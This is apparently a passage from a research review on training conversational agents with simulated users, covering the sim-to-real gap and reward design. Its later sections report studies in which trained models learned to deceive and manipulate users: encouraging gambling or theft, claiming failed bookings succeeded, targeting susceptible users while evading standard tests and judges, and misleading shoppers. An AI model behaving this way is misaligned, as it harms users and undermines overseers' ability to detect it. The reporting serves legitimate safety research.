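An agent's score with simulated users usually differs from its score with people. Roboticists call the equivalent problem in their field the sim-to-real gap, and Zhou and colleagues use the term for dialogue too. A gap of constant size would do little harm in training. If an agent improved from 60% to 80% with simulated users and from 45% to 65% with people, its developer would overestimate its score with people by 15 points each time but still end up with a better agent. The danger is overfitting, in which the agent adapts to the habits of one simulated user or rater and improves only in the simulation.

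To rule it out, people have to compare the agent before and after training. GDP-Zero's live test involved no training, and the agents that learned from imagined and rewritten conversations were tested with only 12 and 15 people. Three larger studies have since tested trained assistants, and their results disagree.

### Writing with CollabLLM

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to help with documents, maths problems and programming. To score a possible reply, their program continues the conversation for up to two more turns with GPT-4o-mini as the user. It does this three times and averages the results. When the task is a document, the simulated user has a finished version of what it wants, and its prompt tells it to begin with vague requests. Each simulated conversation earns

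reward = similarity to the target − min(λ · tokens, 1) + interactivity

With λ = 0.0001, the penalty for a 2,000-token conversation is 0.2. A language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1 and gives the highest score to an assistant that asks all the relevant questions.

The best-known variant of the trained assistant learned from preferences between its own replies. In simulated tests on documents, it raised similarity from 0.32 to 0.37 and interactivity from 0.46 to 0.92, and it shortened conversations from 2,490 to 2,000 tokens. Under the formula, these changes give gains of about 0.05 for similarity, 0.05 for length and 0.46 for interactivity. Most of the improvement was therefore in interactivity, which the reward measures directly, and much less was in the finished document.

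In the test with people, 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the starting model, the same model prompted to ask questions, or the trained assistant. The workers noted some ideas, had at least eight exchanges with the assistant, and then rated the document and the interaction from 1 to 10.

| | Starting model | Trained assistant |
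|---|---|---|
| Rated the document "very good" (9–10) | 39.3% | 56.9% |
| Found the assistant highly engaging | 42.6% | 63.8% |

People using the trained assistant also finished 10.4% sooner than those using the starting model, and 15.6% sooner than those using the prompted one, which tended to ask unnecessary questions.

The 17.6-point difference in document ratings appears to be the "17.6%" increase in satisfaction reported in the paper's abstract. The percentages are consistent with groups of 61 and 58 people, which would give the difference a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 35 points. The difference in engagement is more convincing, with an interval from about 4 to 39 points.

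Training also led to more unnecessary questions. In a separate test on questions about short stories, a version trained on programming tasks asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, compared with 16% for the starting model, but it did so in 28% of clear cases, up from 10%.

### Changing only the simulated user

Suh and colleagues tested how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B as assistants with GRPO, changing only the simulated user. The role-played user was the larger Qwen2.5-14B with a prompt adapted from CollabLLM. The fine-tuned user was the same 14B model after training on the user side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations.

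In each training run, the assistant held roughly 96,000 conversations of up to five turns. At the prices in the earlier example, that many conversations with paid users would have cost about $800,000. Two language models scored the assistant's helpfulness in each conversation, using a summary of what the user wanted. Training with the role-played user raised the average score with that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100.

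They then recruited 283 people on Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person chose a topic for a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. At every turn, two anonymous assistants replied side by side, and the person picked the better reply and explained the choice. The conversation continued from that reply for at least five turns in all. The table counts a tie as half a win:

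| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-played user, against starting model | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user, against starting model | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user, against trained with role-played user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

A 20-point rise in simulation thus made no detectable difference with real people. The interval rules out a large benefit from role play, although a win rate of nearly 55% would still fit the data. The benefit from the fine-tuned user is clear but modest. At a win rate of 58.1%, people choose the trained assistant's reply an average of 2.9 times in five turns, compared with 2.5 if they had no preference.

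Participants often described this assistant's writing as personal and natural, though some found it too long. They liked the thorough drafts from the assistant trained with the role-played user but often found them stiff and full of bullet points.

### Where the twenty points went

One way to look for overfitting is to test each assistant with simulated users it was not trained with. Suh and colleagues did this with five simulated users, including the two described above. The third was a role-played user given a real person's first message. The fourth also had a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user or one who makes many typing errors. The fifth, which was not used to train any assistant, was a second fine-tuned user, trained on later conversations with different versions of ChatGPT.

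| Simulated user in the test | Starting model | Trained with role play | Trained with role play, real openings and personas | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role play, real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role play, real openings and personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

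The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored highest in every row, even with the role-played users. A developer who tested only with the role-played user would have seen almost no difference between the first and last trained assistants in the table, which scored 88.5 and 88.7, but their scores were nearly ten points apart with the second fine-tuned user.

The gap between assistants also grew during conversations with the fine-tuned user. Both assistants scored lower in longer conversations, but the one trained with role play and real openings declined faster than the one trained on the fine-tuned user's messages. With a role-played user, their scores stayed roughly level, presumably because such a user's later messages are no harder to answer than its earlier ones.

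Suh and colleagues' conclusion that assistants trained with role play fail to generalise is too strong for these scores. The assistant in the second column gained 20 points with its own simulated user and still gained 12 with either fine-tuned user. Overfitting to the simulated user explains the eight-point difference, but not why people saw no improvement despite the remaining 12-point gain.

The raters may explain part of the rest. The same two language models provided the reward in training and the scores in this table, so an assistant that had learned what they rate highly would score well with any simulated user. A larger lead in score also didn't correspond to a stronger human preference. When talking to the fine-tuned user, the role-play-trained assistant scored 12 points higher than the starting model, and people preferred it 50.6% of the time. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned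 user scored only 9.6 points higher than the role-play-trained one, yet people preferred it 57.3% of the time.

The difference in tasks could also contribute, because the simulated conversations covered many subjects while the participants only wrote documents. The participants would have to rate some of the simulated conversations to separate these explanations.

### Other judges and real conversations

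WildBench provides a partial check on the raters. It contains 1,024 difficult tasks from real conversations, each with a list of about 11 requirements. An assistant writes the next reply, and in this study three language models that had played no part in training voted on whether the reply met each requirement. When two assistants are compared on a task, the one whose reply meets more requirements wins.

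| Training | Requirements met | Wins against starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Role play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role play, real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role play, real openings and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned user | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Single replies in real conversations | 61.0% | 67.9% |

With new judges, the gain from plain role play almost disappeared, which agrees with the human result. Real openings and personas made role play more useful, but the fine-tuned simulated user still did better. Its largest advantage over plain role play was 12.9 percentage points, in creative writing, but Suh and colleagues found no significant difference in maths or programming. They suggest that tasks with a correct answer depend more on problem-solving ability than on how the assistant deals with the user.

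The last row of the table most weakens the case for simulation. The assistant in that row learned without a simulated user, by writing the next reply in real WildChat conversations, with the same judges and learning algorithm as the others. It did about as well as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user, winning 49.3% of their direct comparisons. It did clearly better than all the assistants trained with role play.

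WildBench favours the single-reply method because it also tests single replies, so it can't reward a question that helps later in the conversation. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored higher, but only by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. No participants compared these two assistants. Fine-tuning the simulated user also requires real conversations, and a developer who has those could use the single-reply method instead. The study therefore shows that a better simulated user trains a better assistant, but not that simulating whole conversations is worth the extra effort when real ones are available.

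### Larger simulated users

A more capable model might be expected to play the user better. Suh and colleagues tested this by replacing the model behind the simulated user and training the 3-billion-parameter assistant again:

| Simulated user | Requirements met on WildBench |
|---|---|
| Role play with personas, Qwen2.5-14B | 57.7% |
| Role play with personas, Qwen3-14B | 57.5% |
| Role play with personas, Qwen3-32B | 59.2% |
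| Fine-tuned, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% |
| Fine-tuned, Qwen2.5-14B | 61.5% |
| Fine-tuned, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.8% |

They report a significant gain from larger fine-tuned users but not from larger role-played ones, though the contrast in their results is a little less sharp. The assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter role-played user beat the one trained with Qwen3-14B in 53.3% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, which just excludes 50%. Among the fine-tuned users, going from 7 to 14 billion parameters made no significant difference, while going to 32 billion did. Each result also comes from a single training run, and the margins don't include variation between runs. The safest conclusion is that fine-tuning mattered more than size, since the smallest fine-tuned user produced a better assistant than the largest role-played one.

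Later work makes the size of this advantage less certain. Naous and colleagues also used WildBench to test the assistants they trained with simulated users. Scored by a separate judge, the assistant trained with an ordinary fine-tuned user met 40.6% of requirements, only 0.8 points more than the one trained with a role-played user, so role play provided nearly the whole benefit. Suh and colleagues had trained the same model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and found a larger difference of 5.1 points, with 42.9% for the fine-tuned user and 37.8% for role play with real openings.

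The two experiments used different judges, and the later one's simulated users had 4 billion parameters instead of 14 billion. If fine-tuned users benefit more from size, smaller ones would lose some of their advantage. But a fine-tuned user with 7 billion parameters did well in the earlier study, so size is probably not the whole explanation. Naous and colleagues did not test their assistants with people.

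Some evidence from tutoring supports fine-tuned simulators. *StudentSim* (2026) trained a simulated student on data from real learners and rewarded a tutor when the student's revised answer was better than its previous one. Expert raters found this tutor more accurate and more personalised than one trained with a prompted student. The raters judged the teaching, so their ratings do not measure how much real students learned.

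### Why role play helped in one study and not in the other

The studies by Wu et al. and Suh et al. used nearly the same instructions for their role-played users and similar writing tasks, but only the first found a benefit. Chance may explain some of the difference. A small benefit would fit the wide intervals in the first study and a true win rate of, say, 53% in the second.

A weak simulated user is a less likely explanation. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B may play the user differently, but stronger models barely improved role play in the WildBench tests. The assistant's size remains a possible explanation. Wu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters, while Suh and colleagues trained models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion. The two smaller models gave almost the same results on WildBench, which suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on size within this range. This similarity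 is weak evidence about an 8-billion-parameter assistant, and weaker still about the far larger models that companies deploy.

The instructions to participants probably helped CollabLLM. Wu and colleagues asked people to answer the assistant's questions and not to paste in all their notes at once. These instructions made participants behave more like the simulated user, which was instructed to start vaguely. They also left more information for an assistant to find out by asking questions. Suh and colleagues based their protocol on this study, so their participants may have received similar advice.

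The two studies also measured different things. CollabLLM's users worked with one assistant throughout and judged the finished document. In the later study, people chose between two replies at every turn, which can undervalue a clarifying question. If someone picks a complete draft over a question about who a blog post is for, the conversation continues from the draft and the assistant that asked never receives an answer. Both assistants contribute to the final document, so the study can't show which one would have reached the user's goal alone.

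This design may have hidden some benefits of planning ahead, but it doesn't easily explain why the role-play-trained assistant lost. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won under the same conditions, and its win rate tended to rise in later turns. Participants' comments on the role-play-trained assistant mostly describe complete drafts in a stiff style, which doesn't suggest that it lost because it asked too many questions.

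The reward is a more promising explanation. Suh and colleagues took their scoring instructions from CollabLLM's paper, but those instructions were for a helpfulness score that Wu and colleagues had used as a baseline and found inferior to their full reward. The score measures whether the assistant addressed the user's intent clearly and usefully. It doesn't compare the result with a document the user has in mind, and it gives no explicit credit for questions. The assistant therefore has little incentive to learn to ask questions when a role-played user readily explains what it wants. CollabLLM's full reward gave credit for questions whether or not the simulated user made them necessary.

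Nobody has tested this by training a separate assistant with each reward and the same role-played user. But a newer trial shows that role play can be enough when the reward depends on information the user holds back.

### Questions about a hidden picture

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (October 2026) trains an assistant to find out what picture a user wants. The training tasks start with detailed descriptions of photographs. A language model splits each description into details, removes one to 15 of them, and rewrites the rest as a short request. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, asks questions and then writes a full description for an image generator.

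The simulated user is Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, given a prompt and the complete description. It answers only what the assistant asks. The reward is the share of missing details that appear in the assistant's final description. For example, if the request omits the colour of a car, the position of a cat and the time of day, and the assistant recovers two of these, it earns 0.67. A language model checks each detail with a yes-or-no question, so a pleasant style can affect the score much less.

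When allowed one question per missing detail, the starting model recovered 28% of the details and the trained assistant recovered 78%. When neither could ask questions, they recovered 15% and 14% respectively, so the assistant had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better.

In a preregistered test, 76 people each completed six rounds, three with the starting model and three with the trained assistant. In each round, they saw a photograph, wrote a request meant to reproduce it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked.

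| Average per round | Starting model | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity between generated image and photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in the dialogue | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 s | 440 s |

The similarity gain compares the image produced after the questions with one produced from the person's first request. This gain was nearly twice as large with the trained assistant, and the adjusted difference was statistically significant. People using the trained assistant also answered fewer questions and finished sooner, although each question and answer was longer.

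The trained assistant's advantage was smaller with people than with simulated users. The study compared texts and images in four ways, and the advantage on the similarity scale was between 0.04 and 0.20 with simulated users and between 0.014 and 0.034 with people. One likely reason is that people's first requests were typically already 74 words long, which left fewer important details to find.

The trial also showed that the researchers had simulated patience incorrectly. They had trained a second assistant with a simulated user who might stop answering at any point, but it did no better with impatient simulated users than the assistant trained with patient ones. The simulated user's patience ran out regardless of how good the questions were, whereas real people stopped earlier with the better assistant, perhaps because they felt they had already told it enough.

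This is the clearest evidence so far that a role-played user can train an assistant that helps people reach a goal. But the task was a favourable one, because participants could look at the photograph whenever they liked, so every question had a definite answer. Someone writing a personal statement may not yet know what they want. The study measured how close the image came to the photograph, not how satisfied people were, and it compared the assistant only with its own starting model.

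### Reducing overfitting

The easiest precaution is to test the assistant with simulated users that it didn't meet in training, as Phan and colleagues did with nine. In Suh and colleagues' study, tests with the second fine-tuned simulated user ranked the trained assistants in the same order as WildBench. But they also showed a 12-point gain for the role-play-trained assistant that did not appear with real people. Testing with new simulated users is therefore more useful for comparing training methods than for proving that any of them helped. Such a test should at least use new judges too.

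Comparing the simulated user's messages with real ones takes even fewer resources, but it can mislead. Suh and colleagues found that simulators tended to train better assistants if their messages matched people's in length and meaning and if they left the conversation at similar points. They found no such link for word length or capitalisation.

Developers can also vary the simulated users during training, just as roboticists vary friction and lighting in a simulation so that a robot can't rely on one exact value of either. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which trains tutors with a single fixed simulated student, warns that the tutors may adapt to that student's mistakes and recommends using several students. The personas on WildBench suggest that this has a limit, since several role-played users can still share the same unrealistic habits.

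A fixed simulator can also become less accurate as training changes the assistant. A simulator fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT has learned how people react to ChatGPT's replies. If the new assistant starts to write very differently, the simulator's predictions become less reliable, and the assistant may learn to exploit the errors. Suh and colleagues suggest periodically letting people use the improved assistant and retraining the simulator on these conversations. This would keep the simulator up to date, but it would require some of the human data collection that simulation was supposed to avoid.

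Other systems update the simulated user without new human data. In *EAU* (2026), a separate AI agent reads the training conversations and revises the simulated user to fix problems such as leaking answers or giving unreliable rewards. *IB-RL* (2026) trains both sides of the conversation by reinforcement learning. In its telesales task, the simulated customers became harder to persuade as the sales agent improved.

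Training both sides can make the agents overfit to each other. When *IB-RL* tested the sales agent with a fixed customer simulator, the agent's success rate rose at first and then fell as it adapted to its training partner. In a negotiation game, agents trained together reached agreement 97% of the time with each other, but only 71% on average when each played against a copy of itself. Training with a fixed partner did not prevent overfitting either. One agent trained with a fixed Qwen model scored 90% with that model but 60% with a DeepSeek model.

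A different remedy is to simulate less of each conversation. The program can start from a real transcript, let the assistant reply, and simulate only the next turn or two, so errors have less time to build up. If each simulated message had a 10% chance of taking the conversation somewhere no real user would, 41% of conversations would go wrong within five messages, but only 19% within two.

Suh and colleagues already use real first messages with their fine-tuned simulated user, and they also propose branching from later points in real conversations. However, a short simulation can miss the benefit of an early question. If the travel agent asks about the budget now but the customer doesn't accept a plan until four turns later, a two-turn simulation will show only the delay. The real transcripts also contain another assistant's replies, which brings back the covariate shift that multi-turn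 training was meant to avoid.

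## When reaching the goal is not in the user's interest

Making simulated users more like people narrows the sim-to-real gap, but it doesn't correct rewards that would be wrong even if real people gave them. Suppose a customer wants a hotel near the beach, and none within the budget is near it. The customer rates the chat 3 out of 5 if the dialogue agent says so, but 5 if it falsely promises a short walk to the sea, because the customer only discovers the falsehood later. A simulated customer that matched people perfectly would give the same ratings, so training would favour the false promise.

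Here the user approves before the consequences occur. In other cases the agent's goal opposes the user's from the start, as in PPDPP's bargaining task, where the agent earned a higher reward by getting the seller to accept a lower price. A more accurate simulation then makes the agent better at achieving its goal against real people's interests.

### More success, less satisfaction

*Towards Human-centered Proactive Conversational Agents* (Deng et al.) compares several ways of building an emotional-support agent by measuring how often the conversation reached its goal and how satisfied the user was at each turn.

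| Method | Success rate | Estimated satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, prompted only | 0.77 | 4.29 |
| Fine-tuning on AI-written conversations (AugESC) | 0.74 | 3.80 |
| Fine-tuning on AI-written conversations with expert-designed strategies (ExTES) | 0.80 | 4.35 |
| RLHF | 0.86 | 3.92 |
| RLHF that models disagreement among raters | 0.88 | 4.09 |

RLHF raised success but lowered satisfaction. Ordinary RLHF merges conflicting preferences by averaging or majority vote, so it can neglect people whose preferences differ from the majority's. The variant in the last row instead learns from the distribution of opinions, and it recovered almost half of the lost satisfaction.

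A language model estimated these satisfaction scores from the transcripts, and no user reported them. The success measure, taken from PPDPP, also relies on a language model's output. RLHF may not have caused the whole drop, since AugESC scored even lower without any reinforcement learning. A lower rating during the conversation also isn't always bad for the user, since a necessary question can be painful at first. The comparison is best read as a warning that success and satisfaction can move in opposite directions, and that a developer who tracks only success won't notice.

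### Learning to manipulate for a thumbs-up

Companies have good reason to train on users' own ratings, which cost nothing and reflect what keeps customers coming back. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated this kind of training in four situations:

| Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| The user wants to give in to a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | To encourage it |
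| The user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | To report a successful booking, or to talk the user out of booking |
| The user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| The user asks a political question | To agree with the user's views, however extreme |

The agent was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to behave safely. In most situations, another copy of the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round of conversations, the program updated the agent, using the top-rated sixteenth as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones, and started again. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one transcript, a pharmacist with a gambling problem considers selling medicine from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained model calls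 the plan clever and advises keeping a close eye on the inventory. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies. Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, and gave the agent notes on each user's character. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the agent learned to encourage their harmful habits while advising everyone else properly. These users were described as gullible or dependent in the notes, but the agent didn't need such an obvious hint. When half the users were susceptible and the only clue was whether a user liked red or blue, it learned to use that preference. With no clue at all, it had to find out who was susceptible by talking to them, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

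The problem is hard to find when a model targets only susceptible users. If 2% of users are susceptible, a developer who reads 50 random transcripts has a 36% chance of seeing none from those users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed little or no change in most of the trained models, and none in the model that targeted 2% of users.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. This barely reduced the harm, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. It did improve scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded that the remedy worked.

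The second was to have GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before the agent learned from them. This often helped, but the agent could still learn from conversations the judge rated borderline. In the booking task, the agent stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. The judge often missed this, even though it had been told that users couldn't see the error and that hiding it was deceptive.

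These conversations had only one or two agent turns. Williams and colleagues also tried up to ten turns and found no significant increase in harm. They suspect this was because training became unstable. If so, better methods of assigning credit over long conversations could also make manipulation more effective.

### Whether people are harder to fool

One objection is that their prompts made these users easy to manipulate. Role-played users also tend to rate generously, as the comparisons with human ratings showed. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and risky choices that users go on to enjoy.

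They reply that the agent needs only a few susceptible users, and that some real people probably do reward bad advice. This is partly persuasive, but the experiment assumed that such people exist and what they respond to, so it can't show how common they are. The booking result depends less on gullibility, since even a sceptical customer can't see that the tool has failed. An agent that has learned tricks that work only on simulated users may also harm real ones, because a false confirmation leaves the customer without a ticket whether or not it earns a good rating.

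El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether an agent that wins over simulated customers also wins over people. They trained two models with about 8 billion parameters to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. A simulated audience of 20 chose between two versions of each message, and the models learned to imitate the winning versions. People then compared product descriptions from a trained Llama model and the original, and chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56%).

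The same training increased misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches by 14%, but only from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more pitches among 1,024 products. Falsehoods therefore can't explain why people preferred the trained model. In social media posts, disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for the other model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for Llama. Harmful content increased after training in 18 of the 20 comparisons, though most of the increases were small. El and Zou's results support the claim that persuasive skill carries over from simulated audiences to people, but the messages were single texts, not conversations.

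Real people are not good at penalising falsehoods. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). In one of their experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 professional canvassers to raise money for Save the Children. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable when participants decided again whether to donate about four and a half months later.

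The AI in that experiment followed a prompt and had no special training on donations. Such training might make it even more persuasive, and the participants' judgement would do little to keep it honest. To find out, researchers would have to test trained agents on people and measure both the agents' methods and their effects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures the two separately, in experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the US, the UK and India.

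### Rating the advice after its consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses approval given before the consequences of a conversation are known. Its method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, simulates those consequences before collecting a rating.

The argument rests on a difference between two estimates of how well the user will fare. In simplified form, they are

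foresight value = Σₛ b(s | conversation) · U(s, choice)

hindsight value = Σₛ P(s) · U(s, choice)

Here, s is a possible state of the world, such as the hotel being near the beach, and U is how good the user's choice turns out to be in that state. The user's belief b depends on what the agent said. The probability P comes from a world model, a program that predicts outcomes without using the agent's claims.

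Suppose booking a hotel near the beach is worth 1, booking a distant one is worth −1 and not booking is worth 0. If the agent makes the customer 90% sure that the hotel is near, the foresight value of booking is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the hotel has only a 10% chance of being near under the world model, the hindsight value of booking is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, whatever the agent says. The agent can get a higher hindsight value only by helping the customer make a better choice, which here is not to book.

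Liang and colleagues also prove that ratings approach the ideal as the simulation covers more future steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, each additional step reduces the largest possible error by 10%. The proof assumes that the rater sees outcomes correctly and chooses between them roughly as the Bradley–Terry model describes.

In their main test, a chatbot advises customers of an online shop:

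1. A simulated customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. Only the chatbot can see the products' features.
2. The customer talks to the chatbots of two shops, and after each conversation buys one of the products or nothing.
3. The world model reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement.
4. The customer says which shop gave the better service.
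5. The chatbot learns from 10,000 such comparisons, either through a reward model or directly.

Ordinary training with simulated feedback skips the third step. To measure how customers really fared, Liang and colleagues gave a purchase that missed the requirement a utility of −1 and no purchase 0. A suitable purchase earned the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the dearer one therefore scores 0.77. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, trained with a reward model and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO:

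| When the customer gave feedback | Average satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the chat | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, yet at least 71% of them bought something that didn't meet their requirement. This minimum can be inferred from the scores because no other outcome has a negative score.

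Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants received a product requirement, asked the chatbot about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers later learned whether the product met the requirement, and could return it. All participants then rated the service again.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
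|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could not tell the two chatbots apart when they first rated them. A developer who tested both with real users but asked for ratings at the end of the chat would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

This also weakens the objection that only simulated users are so easily misled. The first chatbot learned from simulated customers' immediate approval, and it misled real people about facts they couldn't check. But the setting made this easy, because participants chose their questions from a short menu, received prewritten answers and spent none of their own money. The study also had no group that used the original model, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the harm of immediate feedback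 and how much from the benefit of hindsight feedback.

### When the simulated consequences are wrong

A world model can make mistakes. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-70B to simulate outcomes, and Liang and colleagues repeated the training with the chatbot's own, much smaller model instead. True utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than −0.71. Their explanation is that the smaller model's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by lying.

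But removing the reward for lying does not make the advice good. If a world model wrongly predicts that every customer enjoys a walking holiday, a travel agent will learn to recommend walking holidays to people with bad knees, and may do so without lying. The argument also fails if the world model takes the conversation as input and treats the agent's claims as true, because the agent can then influence both the customer and the predicted outcome.

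A simulated outcome can also be correct but incomplete. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950. The chatbot trained with hindsight named only the $950 one and called it the only suitable option. The customer bought it and found that the racks were adjustable, so the outcome gave them no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues tested a version that reveals the features of all the products, which would expose this omission. Outside a simulation, people rarely learn how the options they rejected would have turned out.

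Shopping is also an easy case because whether the purchase was right depends on one fact. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not be enough when consequences unfold over several stages, as they would after career or medical advice.

### Rewarding honesty directly

Letting users rate the agent in hindsight doesn't help if their ratings aren't the reward. An AI travel agent trained to maximize commission still has the same incentive to mislead customers, however much they regret the trip. The developer would have to penalize deception itself.

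Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure deception by its effect on the listener. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

(distance from the truth after the conversation − distance before it) / number of the agent's messages

In one task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house with five features, each either present or absent. A language model estimates how strongly the buyer believes that each feature is present. Suppose the buyer starts 50% sure about each, which gives a total distance from the truth of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. An honest seller who makes the buyer 90% sure of the right answer on every feature reduces the distance to 0.5. Over four messages, the score is (0.5 − 2.5) / 4 = −0.5. If the seller is honest about four features but makes the buyer 90% sure that a small house is spacious,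 the distance is 1.3 and the score is −0.3.

The dishonest seller scores worse, as intended, but the score is still negative, so the buyer knows more than before. The measure counts all features equally, so several unimportant truths can outweigh a lie about the one thing the buyer cares about. Its scores still correlated fairly well (0.79) with the deception ratings that 20 people gave to 60 conversations. The correlation was 0.61 for a count of false statements and 0.74 for an older measure, which records how much the listener's beliefs change in either direction.

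Abdulhai and colleagues used the measure to compare base models with versions trained to follow instructions, a process that often includes RLHF. With the measure rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this training reduced Llama-3.1-70B's score from 0.52 to 0.33 when the model gave nutrition advice, but raised it from 0.20 to 0.67 when the model sold houses. General safety training thus seems to offer little protection when misleading the listener helps complete the task.

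They then trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B as a house seller in conversations with a simulated buyer:

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-trained model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Training on task reward alone | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Training on task reward and honesty | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Training on honesty, with PPO | 0.40 | 0.11 |

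The 77.6% reduction in deception that Abdulhai and colleagues report compares the last row with the instruction-trained model. They describe the loss of task reward as insignificant, but the reward fell by about a quarter, which would matter to a company selling houses. It isn't clear that honesty caused the drop, because the seller trained only to succeed did no better. This also limits the result, because the experiment never tested the penalty against an effective seller's incentive to lie. Imitating filtered conversations reduced deception by less but kept the full task reward.

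The method also requires a list of true facts to compare with the listener's beliefs. A developer can write one for a house, but not for advice on whether to leave a job. The trained seller's score also comes from simulated beliefs, so the seller could have learned to raise it without informing a real buyer.

Penalizing regret would not require such a list. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) trained an agent to ask for charitable donations and subtracted reward when donors were likely to go back on their promise. In simulation, this reduced changes of mind and slightly increased donations. But the network that predicted changes of mind explained only about 6% of their variation, and the agent was not tested with people. Fewer withdrawals could mean that donors were happier with their decision or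 that the agent pressured them more to keep to it. The agent also estimates each user's personality at every turn and adapts its strategy, an ability that Williams and colleagues' model used to find susceptible users.

### Judging an agent that plans better than its judges

All these remedies assume that somebody can recognise a good result. Deng and colleagues point out that RLHF depends on people being more capable than the model they supervise. If a future agent became much more intelligent than people, people could no longer reliably supervise it on tasks they didn't understand. For example, a tutoring agent might spend a week on what looks like a detour to correct a misconception that every rater missed. The raters would mark it down, and training would remove the better plan. They might also reward a plan whose flaw they couldn't see.

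Simulation doesn't solve this problem, because an accurate simulated user makes the same mistakes as people. A more capable judge might avoid them, but developers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels, so it scores lower when it is right and the labels are wrong.

Deng and colleagues propose "superalignment", meaning methods to ensure that even agents more intelligent than people reliably follow human intentions. This describes what a solution must achieve, but not how to achieve it.

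Hindsight is a more concrete but partial answer, because people can often judge a result without understanding the plan that led to it. A student who can now prove the theorem can tell that the tutoring worked without knowing why the tutor took a detour. Liang and colleagues expect their method to improve as world models become more capable, and argue that the world model doesn't itself need to be aligned with human values to be useful. This argument seems reasonable when the model only has to report a television's resolution, but it is less convincing when the same model both proposes a complicated plan and predicts its results, because the same mistake could lead it to recommend a bad plan and predict that the plan will succeed.

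Hindsight also relies on the user's values staying the same, which Liang and colleagues assume in their mathematics, but a long conversation can change those values. If an agent talks someone out of an ambition, that person may later be content without it, and then both they and an accurate simulation of them would rate the agent highly.
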